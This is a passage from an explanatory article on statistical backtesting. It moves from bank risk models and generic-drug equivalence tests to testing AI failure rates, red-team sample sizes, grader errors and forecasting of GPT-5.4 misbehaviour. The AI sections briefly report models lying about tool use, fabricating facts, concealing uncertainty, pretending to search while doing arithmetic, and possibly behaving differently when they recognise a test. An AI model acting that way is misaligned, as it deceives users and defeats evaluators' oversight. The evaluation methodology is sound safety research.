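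The comparative VaR backtest separates the two models. When the bank used the informed model and the standard was the simplistic one, the bank's result was green 88 percent of the time and yellow 12 percent. Swapping the models only reverses the sign of the test statistic, so a bank using the simplistic model would get a red result 88 percent of the time. Calibration checks can miss this difference because they can pass a forecaster who ignores useful information.

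Nolde and Ziegel found a similar problem with more realistic data. They simulated returns with changing volatility and a skewed distribution, and evaluated the forecasts on 5,000 days. Some methods that assumed the wrong distribution still had almost exactly the expected share of exceptions at the 99 percent level. They argue that comparative backtests should supplement the traditional ones, which remain useful for checking whether a model is adequate.

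Comparing models also helps in choosing a replacement for a rejected one, which a consistency test does not address. A bank whose own model is rejected falls back on the regulator's standard formula, but Fissler and colleagues note that this formula might fail the same backtest and could be worse than the model it replaces. Similarly, the earthquake forecast HKJ failed several consistency tests in California, but no rival was significantly more informative.

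### Who has to prove what

A comparative backtest can start from either of two null hypotheses. The first is that the bank's model predicts at least as well as the standard model, so the bank passes unless the data show its model to be worse. The second is that the bank's model predicts no better than the standard model, so the bank passes only if the data show its model to be better. Nolde and Ziegel point out that the second lets the regulator control the chance of approving an inferior model.

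Using both hypotheses produces three zones. The result is green if the bank's model is significantly better than the comparison model, red if it is significantly worse, and yellow if the difference is not significant. The Basel zones show how strongly the data contradict the hypothesis that the bank's model is accurate, while these comparative zones show which of two models the data favour. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that a cautious regulator would fail a bank in the yellow zone because the bank has not shown that its model is better, while a lenient one would pass it. According to the paper, no regulator was known to use the comparative zones. The current Basel rules still rely on counting exceptions.

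A comparative test can pass a bad model if the benchmark model is worse, so regulators would need to maintain a good benchmark. Many scores are suitable for VaR, and which model does better may depend on the score used. Fissler and colleagues consider the choice of score for regulatory use an open question of great practical importance.

Nolde and Ziegel also suggest reversing the burden of proof in the ordinary backtest. If banks tend to report a VaR that is too low, a prudent regulator would presume that it is too low until the evidence shows otherwise. But even a year without exceptions would not be enough evidence at the 5 percent level, because a model with exactly 99 percent coverage has such a year 8.1 percent of the time. A bank would need 299 days without an exception, and an accurate model would achieve that only 5 percent of the time, so the rule would force banks to overstate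 their risk.

A tolerance makes the reversed test easier to pass. Suppose the regulator wanted to keep out models with coverage of 97 percent or less but would accept anything better. A bank would then pass with two exceptions or fewer, which a model with 97 percent coverage would achieve only 1.9 percent of the time. An accurate model would still pass only 54 percent of the time, but a longer test period would raise that figure.

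### Default forecasts at European banks

Banks also forecast how many borrowers will fail to repay their loans. They sort borrowers into rating grades and give each grade a *probability of default* (PD). *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, tested these forecasts for loans to small and medium-sized companies, using 2,250 yearly results for rating grades at 45 banks from 2017 to 2024.

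The standard test fails a grade with n borrowers if its default rate reaches

PD + 1.645 √[PD(1 − PD)/n].

The test flagged 301 of the 2,250 results, and those 301 accounted for 16.7 percent of the money at risk. Two faults in the test make that percentage too high.

Whether a grade of borrowers passes depends partly on sample size. If a bank forecasts a default rate of 0.83 percent and the actual rate is 0.92 percent, the grade passes with 500 or 3,000 borrowers but fails with 50,000. In the real data, one grade with 9,493 borrowers and about €29 billion of exposure had a forecast rate of 1.54 percent and an actual rate of 1.75 percent. Raising the forecast by less than 0.04 percentage points would have turned its fail into a pass and reduced the share of failing exposure in 2023 from 17.2 to 13.5 percent.

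The other fault is the assumption that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, and a bad year often follows another. The researchers represented this by giving borrower i in year t a creditworthiness of

zᵢₜ = √ρ yₜ + √(1 − ρ) uᵢₜ, with yₜ = ψ yₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

Here yₜ is the state of the economy, uᵢₜ is the borrower's own luck and eₜ is a new shock to the economy. The borrower defaults if z falls below a cutoff. ρ sets how strongly borrowers depend on the economy, and ψ sets how long good or bad times last. For 200 borrowers with a 5 percent probability of default, the 95 percent limit is 15 defaults if borrowers default independently. It rises to 20 if ρ is 5 percent, and to 27 if ψ is also 80 percent.

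In simulations with ρ at 5 percent, the standard test rejected correct forecasts 10 to 37 percent of the time, instead of the nominal 5 percent. The problem was worst with many borrowers, because a large sample averages out individual luck but not the effect of the economy. A test that corrected for both parameters brought the rate back to about 5 percent.

On the real data, the corrected test flagged only 2.9 to 3.5 percent of exposure, with ρ between 5 and 10 percent and ψ at 80 percent. Eight years of data were too few to estimate these parameters formally, but they suggested a ψ of about 40 percent, which raises the flagged share to 5.5 percent when ρ is 5 percent. The correction also reduces the test's power, which the simulations did not measure. In the example with 200 borrowers and a limit of 27 defaults, a grade with a true default rate of 10 percent, twice the forecast, would pass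 about three times in four.

To measure how much the errors mattered, the researchers raised the PD of each failing grade until it would just pass, then recalculated the banks' *Tier 1 capital ratio*, which compares their highest-quality capital with their risk-weighted assets. The ratio for all the banks together was 15.7 percent. It would fall by about 0.10 percentage points based on the standard test, or 0.04 based on the corrected test with ρ at 5 percent and ψ at 80 percent. So although one-sixth of all exposure failed, the overall shortage of capital was small, but the effect at one bank was 1.4 percentage points.

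As with the Canadian VaR figures, the forecasts were cautious on average, with a weighted PD about 1.5 times the actual default rate. The researchers tested only for forecasts that were too low, and they did not let one bank's caution offset another's error, because one bank's capital cannot cover another's losses.

### When "no difference" meant a pass

Drug regulators were more worried about false acceptance. A generic medicine contains the same active ingredient as the original, but the body may absorb it differently. Researchers usually give both products to the same volunteers on separate occasions, then use blood samples to compare total exposure to the drug over time and its peak concentration. If the generic's average exposure is 95 percent of the original's, the ratio is 0.95.

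Researchers once commonly tested the null hypothesis that the two averages were equal, and treated a nonsignificant result as evidence of equivalence. This put the burden of proof on whoever doubted the generic. It also favored small, noisy studies, because they rarely detect a significant difference.

The table below compares this approach with the *equivalence test* that replaced it, for a case where a person's exposure to the drug varies by about 30 percent from one occasion to the next.

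| Volunteers | Test of no difference: identical product passes | Test of no difference: product delivering 25% less passes | Equivalence test: identical product passes | Equivalence test: product delivering 25% less passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95% | 44% | 15% | 1% |
| 24 | 95% | 11% | 60% | 1% |
| 48 | 95% | 0.4% | 95% | 0.3% |

Under the test of no difference, companies had no reason to run a large study, and a company with a bad product would do best to run the smallest one the regulator allowed. With 1,000 volunteers, even a generic that delivered 97 percent as much drug as the original would fail about 62 percent of the time. Under the equivalence test, a larger study improves the chance of passing only if the product is good.

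For a time, researchers tried to fix the old test by also requiring 80 percent power to detect a 20 percent difference. In a 1987 paper, Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared this "power approach" with a procedure of two one-sided tests and found the two one-sided tests better in most cases. Under the power approach, noisier studies that still had enough power could pass with larger observed differences than more precise studies could. The power approach was more likely to pass equivalent products only where its chance of passing a non-equivalent one was above 5 percent.

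### Two one-sided tests and the 80 to 125 percent rule

An equivalence test takes a discrepancy larger than the tolerance as its null hypothesis. For most medicines, regulators set the tolerance at a ratio between 80 and 125 percent. The limits are symmetrical on a ratio scale, since 1/0.80 = 1.25, so the verdict does not depend on which product comes first in the ratio. Researchers therefore work with logarithms. If d is the estimated log ratio and s is its standard error, they calculate

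T₁ = (d − ln 0.80)/s and T₂ = (ln 1.25 − d)/s.

A large T₁ is evidence that the ratio is above 80 percent, and a large T₂ is evidence that it is below 125 percent. The product passes only if both are significant at the 5 percent level. Equivalently, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio must lie entirely between 80 and 125 percent. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each of the two tests leaves out 5 percent at one end.

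Suppose a precise study with 48 volunteers finds a ratio of 93 percent, with a standard error of 0.031 on the log scale. T₁ is about 4.9 and T₂ about 9.5, both above the critical value of 1.68. The 90 percent interval runs from 88 to 98 percent, so the product passes. It would have failed the old test, because the 95 percent interval, from 87 to 99 percent, excludes 100 percent.

Suppose a noisy study with 12 volunteers finds a ratio of 85 percent, with a standard error of 0.12. T₁ is about 0.5, below the critical value of 1.81, so the product fails. The 90 percent interval runs from 68 to 106 percent. The product would have passed the old test, because its 95 percent interval includes 100. The two tests give opposite results for both studies, and in each case a patient would want the equivalence test's result.

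The 20 percent figure is based on a medical judgement that smaller differences in exposure are unimportant for most drugs. Statistics can limit the chance of passing a product outside the tolerance but cannot determine how wide the tolerance should be. For drugs where a small change in dose can cause harm or stop the treatment from working, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) narrows the range to about 90 to 111 percent.

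Generics typically differ from the original by much less than 20 percent, because the rule requires the whole confidence interval to fit inside the range. Davit and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 2,070 studies of generics that the agency approved between 1996 and 2007, and found an average difference of about 3.6 percent for total exposure and 4.4 percent for peak concentration.

Reversing the burden of proof does not protect against every kind of poor study. Random noise widens the confidence interval and makes a pass less likely, but some errors make two treatments look alike, such as patients in both groups of a trial not taking their pills. Fissler and colleagues cite European guidance that includes a warning about this problem in equivalence trials and a statement that proof of superiority is more convincing. A bank regulator who required a model to beat the standard one would follow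 the stricter of these two practices.

### Drugs that vary too much for the rule

Some drugs produce very different blood levels in the same person from one dose to the next, even when the pills are identical. Regulators call a drug *highly variable* if this variation is 30 percent or more. If it is 50 percent, a study comparing the original product with itself in 24 volunteers would fail more than nine times in ten. At that level, a study of an identical generic would need about 80 volunteers for an 80 percent chance of passing, compared with about 10 for a drug that varies by 15 percent.

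Regulators could simply demand larger studies, but that would expose more healthy people to the drug. Patients who take a highly variable drug also already experience large swings in exposure. The EMA therefore lets companies widen the limits for peak concentration to

exp(±0.760 s_R),

where s_R is the standard deviation of the original product's log concentration within the same person. At 30 percent variation, this gives the usual 80 to 125 percent. At 40 percent it gives about 75 to 134 percent. At 50 percent it gives about 70 to 143 percent, and the limits stop widening there. The company must also justify on medical grounds why a larger difference in peak concentration would not matter. The FDA uses a similar method for both peak concentration and total exposure, with limits that widen faster and have no cap.

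This exception again rewards noise to some extent, since a product with more measured variation faces an easier test. Both agencies limit this problem by calculating the variation only from the original product, which volunteers must take at least twice, so a generic's own variation doesn't widen the limits. Both also require the estimated ratio to stay between 80 and 125 percent, however wide the limits become. Careless measurement could still inflate the original's apparent variation. Because the limits depend on an estimate, the chance of passing a product that should fail can also exceed 5 percent, especially when the true variation is close to the 30 percent cutoff.

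## Testing whether an AI system's failure rate is below a limit

An evaluator can place the burden of proof on an AI system, as drug regulators place it on a generic. The evaluator sets a limit L on the failure rate, presumes that the system's true rate p is at or above it, and passes the system only if the results would be unlikely in that case:

H₀: p ≥ L, against H₁: p < L.

A generic drug has to pass two one-sided tests, but an AI system needs to pass only one because its failure rate cannot be too low. If the evaluator tests at the 5 percent significance level, a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

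### Clean runs and permitted failures

The simplest rule passes the system only if n trials produce no failures. A trial might be one prompt and the system's reply. A system exactly at the limit has a clean run with probability (1 − L)ⁿ, so holding false acceptance to 5 percent requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L).

For a limit of 1 percent, this gives 299 trials. For low limits, the answer is always close to 3/L.

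The rule often rejects systems whose failure rate is below the limit. A system that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and one that fails 0.1 percent of the time has only a 74 percent chance. A longer test that permits a few failures has the same rate of false acceptance and far fewer false rejections.

| True failure rate | Passes with 299 trials, no failures | Passes with 1,049 trials, up to 5 failures | Passes with 1,950 trials, up to 12 failures |
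|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A system that fails 0.5 percent of the time needs about 2,000 trials to have an 80 percent chance of passing. A system closer to the limit needs more. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies such tests to trained control systems, notes that 45 episodes without a failure are enough for a limit of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence, but that the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

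In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot skill passed if it succeeded in at least 95 of 100 test episodes with no safety aborts. A skill with a true abort rate of 1 percent would get through 100 episodes without an abort 37 percent of the time. One version of a skill for placing a phone on a stand passed with no aborts, while another failed with one. The researchers then ran four borderline skills on 300 new layouts each. The results confirmed both verdicts on bowl stacking and suggested that the phone skill that failed had done so by chance. A skill for hanging up mugs had an abort rate of about 1 percent, which 100 episodes are too few to distinguish from an acceptable rate.

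### A safer system always passes more often

Suppose a system passes with c failures or fewer in n independent trials. Its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σₖ₌₀ᶜ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The derivative with respect to p is

−n C(n − 1, c) pᶜ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᶜ,

which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Lowering the failure rate therefore always raises the chance of passing.

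We can also show this without calculus by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each trial and counting a failure whenever the number is below the system's failure rate, p. If we use the same random numbers for two systems, the safer one fails only on trials where the other also fails, so it can never have more failures. This argument holds for any number of trials and permitted failures, whichever side has the burden of proof.

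The count itself therefore cannot cause the reversal seen in earthquake testing. A vague earthquake forecast could pass because the forecaster chose what the data had to match, but in a failure-rate test the evaluator chooses the limit, so the developer gains nothing from being vague.

More data also make a system with a failure rate below the limit more likely to pass, whereas they make almost every forecast fail a consistency test. A system that fails 0.9 percent of the time passes the 1,950-trial test only about 11 percent of the time. With 100,000 trials and correspondingly more failures allowed, it passes about 94 percent of the time.

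### Very low limits

Even a large test can easily miss an unsafe system when the harm is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the chance that a system with a given rate of harmful replies would produce none in a red-team evaluation, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
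| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough to test a limit of 1 percent. Testing a limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 prompts if false acceptance is held to 5 percent, which is more than any of the eight contains. A limit of 1 in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for bigger test suites and rely on other kinds of evidence.

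Kaur also measures how much a clean run should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. After 299 clean trials, the odds that a system fails 1 percent of the time rather than 0.5 percent fall by a factor of only about 4.5, because a system with a 0.5 percent failure rate would usually have failed at least once too. A tenfold shift takes 458 clean trials. Comparing two systems takes even more testing. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent with 80 percent power takes about 3,700 prompts for each system.

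In one of Kaur's comparisons, with 520 prompts and the same two rates, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply. Both results, even the harmful reply, favour the lower rate, because a 1 percent system would produce about five harmful replies on average and a 0.5 percent system between two and three. At much lower rates, a single harmful reply is evidence against the system, and much stronger evidence than a clean run.

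Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for failure limits as low as one in a billion. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer then uses a tool, RoMA, to make small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a camera image. For each change, RoMA records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they do not, and uses the tail of the fitted curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the estimates over many inputs and adds a margin of error calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is within the limit.

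Fitting a curve uses near misses as well as failures, so it can give an estimate even when no failure occurs. However, the estimate depends on the shape of the tail, where there are few data. In one check on text with typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed, but RoMA still estimated a language model's robustness at 94.44 percent, when the exact figure was 94.61 percent. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure limit of 5 percent, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

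Hoeffding's inequality does not help at such low limits either. Reducing its margin to one in a billion at 99 percent confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs, while a test with no failures would need 4.6 billion trials. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system, but they call this a proof of concept and did not certify a real system. The certificate would cover only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks.

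### Stopping early

Trials can be expensive, so an evaluator may want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. *CORE-RL* suggests adding trials only while a pass still seems feasible. With ordinary tests, this raises the rate of false acceptance. Suppose an evaluator passes a system if it has no failures in 299 trials. Otherwise, the evaluator continues to 473 trials and allows one failure, then to 628 and allows two. Used alone, each rule has a 5 percent chance of passing a system with a 1 percent failure rate, but together they have about a 9 percent chance. Someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true null hypothesis, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

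Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, solve this with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The evaluator compares the limit with a lower rate that a good system might have. For 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio after k failures in n trials is

R = (0.995/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (0.005/0.01)ᵏ.

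Each successful trial raises R by about 0.5 percent, and each failure halves it. The system passes when R reaches an upper limit and fails when R drops to a lower one. Wald's approximate limits are 0.80/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 for a test that holds false acceptance to about 5 percent and gives a system with a 0.5 percent failure rate about an 80 percent chance of passing. A system with no failures passes after 551 trials, and each failure adds about 139 trials to that number. A system that fails three of the first 100 trials fails the test.

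By rough calculation, the 0.5 percent system needs 1,200 to 1,400 trials on average, compared with 1,950 in the fixed test. A 1 percent system needs 700 to 850. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40 percent when the system lacks the capability. These are averages, and testing a system with a failure rate between the two values can take much longer.

Raising the upper limit from 16 to 20 guarantees that the chance of false acceptance is at most 5 percent, no matter when the evaluator stops. If the true rate is 1 percent, the expected value of R stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call a running score with this kind of guarantee an *e-process*. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to build confidence intervals that remain valid at every step of an AI evaluation.

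*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method in which the evaluator stops testing once the estimated failure rate is precise enough. The stopping rule does not affect the Bayesian calculation, but the calculation alone does not cap false acceptance at 5 percent. The calculation can also be wrong if the evaluator chooses later test items based on earlier results, or if the system changes during the test.

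### Testing many capabilities

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once. Suppose a system is exactly at the limit on 20 of them. If each test has a 5 percent false acceptance rate and the tests are independent, the developer will wrongly declare at least one capability absent 64 percent of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has a level of 0.25 percent, and the required clean run grows from 299 trials to 597. They also offer a correction based on R. J. Simes's method, which uses the whole set of p-values.

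Whether the tests need a correction for multiple testing depends on how the results are used. If a developer reports each capability separately, every wrong report matters, so the tests need a correction. If release requires a pass on all 20 tests, they don't, because a system over one limit must still pass the test for that limit and has at most a 5 percent chance of doing so. The two one-sided tests for generic drugs also need no correction, because a drug must pass both.

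Requiring 20 passes increases false rejection. A system with a 0.1 percent failure rate on every test would pass all 20 only about once in 400 attempts if each test had 299 trials and allowed no failures. If each test had 1,950 trials and allowed 12 failures, the system would almost always pass them all.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little statistical power to test the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims.

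### How a grader can fail the safer system

These calculations assume that the evaluator counts failures correctly. In large evaluations a *grader*, usually another AI model, decides which replies to flag as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how its mistakes affect the count. If the grader flags a share s of real failures and a share f of harmless replies, the expected share of flagged replies is

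q = s p + f (1 − p).

Suppose system A truly fails 0.2 percent of the time and system B 0.6 percent. The grader catches every real failure, but it also flags 1 percent of A's harmless replies and 0.2 percent of B's, so it flags about 1.2 percent of A's replies and 0.8 percent of B's overall. With 20,000 trials and a 1 percent limit on flags, B passes about 91 percent of the time and A almost never does, although A's true failure rate is a third of B's. More trials would make B even more likely to pass and A even less likely.

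Something similar has happened with real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two graders often mistook a characteristic safe reply from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Measured failure rates can be misleading even when a grader has the same overall accuracy on each system. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the grader correctly judges about 80 percent of each system's replies, yet the measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent.

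*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human labels on 6,442 replies to attempted attacks. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. They overstated how often the attacks succeeded, and some popular attacks seemed effective largely because the graders counted failed attempts as successes.

A grader that misses failures causes false acceptance instead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for AI agents that handle customers' transactions and found that it caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If a grader catches 20 percent of failures and never flags a harmless reply, it flags only 0.8 percent of replies from a system that fails 4 percent of the time, so that system can pass a 1 percent limit. To test for a true rate of 1 percent, the evaluator would have to set the limit on flags at 0.2 percent, which takes 1,497 trials without a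 flag instead of 299.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, make this adjustment part of the test. People label a small sample to estimate s and f, and the grader labels a much larger one. The limit on flags becomes

L′ = f + (s − f) L.

The researchers then lower the pass mark to allow for chance variation in both samples. In the example above, the adjusted limit is 1.99 percent for A and 1.20 percent for B, so both systems would correctly pass with enough data.

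The evaluator can also solve the equation for the true failure rate, using a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Both methods need a separate estimate of the grader's errors for each system. If the evaluator instead uses the average false-flag rate, 0.6 percent, for both A and B, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.6 percent for A and 0.2 percent for B. The true rates are 0.2 percent for A and 0.6 percent for B.

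Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and the graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the same grader error rates, the worse model ranked above the better one with high confidence.

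Feng and colleagues also derived the conditions under which their method has more power than the human labels alone, and these are demanding when failures are rare. If a system fails 0.2 percent of the time and the limit is 1 percent, a grader that catches every failure adds power only if it flags less than about 0.2 percent of harmless replies. A grader that never flags a harmless reply must catch more than about 96 percent of failures. These figures assume large random samples, and the researchers warn that their approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare. One of their main illustrations uses a much higher limit of 25 percent.

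A simpler remedy for false flags is to have people read the flagged replies. In the example with 20,000 trials, they would find about 40 real failures among A's 240 flags and 120 among B's 160, which ranks the systems correctly. Missed failures are harder to find. To show that fewer than 0.1 percent of the unflagged replies are failures, people would have to read 2,995 of them without finding one.

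### When trials are not independent

The binomial formulas also assume that each trial provides new information. Test writers often produce many versions of one prompt, and a system that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. A common correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 300 prompts are worth about 88 independent ones.

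Kaur calls this a rough approximation and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each family has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. Under this model, a system with an average failure rate of 1 percent has about a 23 percent chance of completing 12 families of 25 prompts without a failure, compared with 41 percent using the design effect and 5 percent if the prompts are treated as independent. Under the beta-binomial model, the evaluator would need 25 families, or 625 prompts, to bring false acceptance back below 5 percent.

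The evaluator must also define what counts as a trial. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of the prompts. Kaur points out that this is a failure rate per prompt rather than per response, although users receive individual responses.

When an expert tries a hundred approaches and bases each on the results of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. If it would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one, finding nothing cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would succeed 90 percent of the time against both, finding nothing is no evidence. The evaluator can estimate the success rate against an unsafe system by running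 the same campaign on a system known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur found that developers almost never report such a rate.

### From test trials to real use

A test with no failures supports a limit on the failure rate only for requests like those tested. If 5 percent of real requests are of a kind the evaluator never tried, and the system fails on 40 percent of them, its overall failure rate is at least 2 percent, whatever the test found. Kaur compared two public test suites with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the tests represent deliberate attacks. Some systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

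A system can have an acceptable average and still have a serious weakness. Zhou and colleagues examined an AI system that extracts information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, above the required 83 percent, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. They proposed an audit that searches for weak categories as it proceeds. In simulations, audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems in which the researchers had planted a weakness. They warn that a system is not robust just because it passes a weak audit.

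Real users can also try repeatedly. If a system completes a dangerous task on 1 percent of independent attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that require several steps in order. In one example, an evaluator tests each of four steps ten times from a prepared starting point, and the system fails every time. The evaluator wants to show, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the system has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the whole task. The results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the system back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the system keeps the steps it has completed.

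These figures assume that the system is never more likely to complete a step in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, and an equal average success rate in real use does not guarantee it. Suppose one user in 100 knows a trick that makes every step work, and no other user can complete any step. Each step then has an average success rate of 1 percent, but one user in 100 would complete a two-step task in two attempts, compared with one in 10,000 if attempts were independent.

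## Checking predicted AI behaviour against observed behaviour

When a developer predicts how often its AI system will misbehave, a check of that prediction compares the data with the developer's own number, not a limit set by an evaluator. Earthquake forecasts are also tested against numbers the forecasters chose, so the problem with consistency tests applies more directly to this kind of AI evaluation than to any other kind. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 includes enough figures to work out the result a consistency test would have given.

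### Simulating a release

Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier version of the system, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new version write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grader, another OpenAI system, labelled each reply for 20 known kinds. The share of replies with a given label was the forecast for that kind. After the release, the same grader labelled replies from real use.

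Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine cover behaviour such as inventing the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, the researchers checked the forecasts against about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They also made retrospective forecasts for two earlier releases, using about 200,000 conversations from each. The samples left out business customers, users who had not agreed to share their data, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files.

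The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first, the *previous rate*, assumes that the new version will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The second uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had led earlier versions to misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are much higher than in normal use, so the researchers used the records of earlier versions to convert the failure rates into predictions for normal use. This second baseline covers only nine of the categories.

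### What changed between registration and publication

The researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the figures for the competing forecasts, and both errors had favoured the simulation. One made the Challenging Prompts forecast look worse than it was. The other was a copying mistake that listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which put the previous-rate forecast at a disadvantage. They corrected both errors and published the results for every stage.

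| Stage | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

A low p-value in this table is evidence that the simulation was better. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either rival. The final p-value against Challenging Prompts is below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes.

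The p-values come from a *sign-flip test*. For each category, the tester subtracts the rival's log-score penalty from the simulation's. If the two were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The tester tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average. Nine categories have 512 combinations, and 24 of them met this condition, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

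### How large the errors were

Across all three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. For GPT-5.4, the median error was a factor of about 1.5. The previous-rate forecast had almost the same median error but was wrong in different cases.

| Category (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 rate | Simulation's forecast | Measured GPT-5.4 rate | Simulation's error | Previous rate's error |
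|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

In "calculator hacking", the system uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour by a factor of 21, by far its largest error.

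The simulation did better in categories where behaviour had changed more. Eleven categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of them. It was more accurate in only three of the nine that changed less. A forecast of "no change" is accurate when little changes, but it cannot predict an increase.

For a release decision, it may be enough to know which way a rate will move. Over the three releases, rates in the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 percent). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, where no version had failed any prompt. Counting each tie as half right would raise its score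 to 65 percent. The simulation was right in five cases where Challenging Prompts was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If each method had been equally likely to be the one that was right in each of those five cases, the simulation would have been right in all five about 3 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that, because the five cases involve only two categories.

### What a consistency test would have concluded

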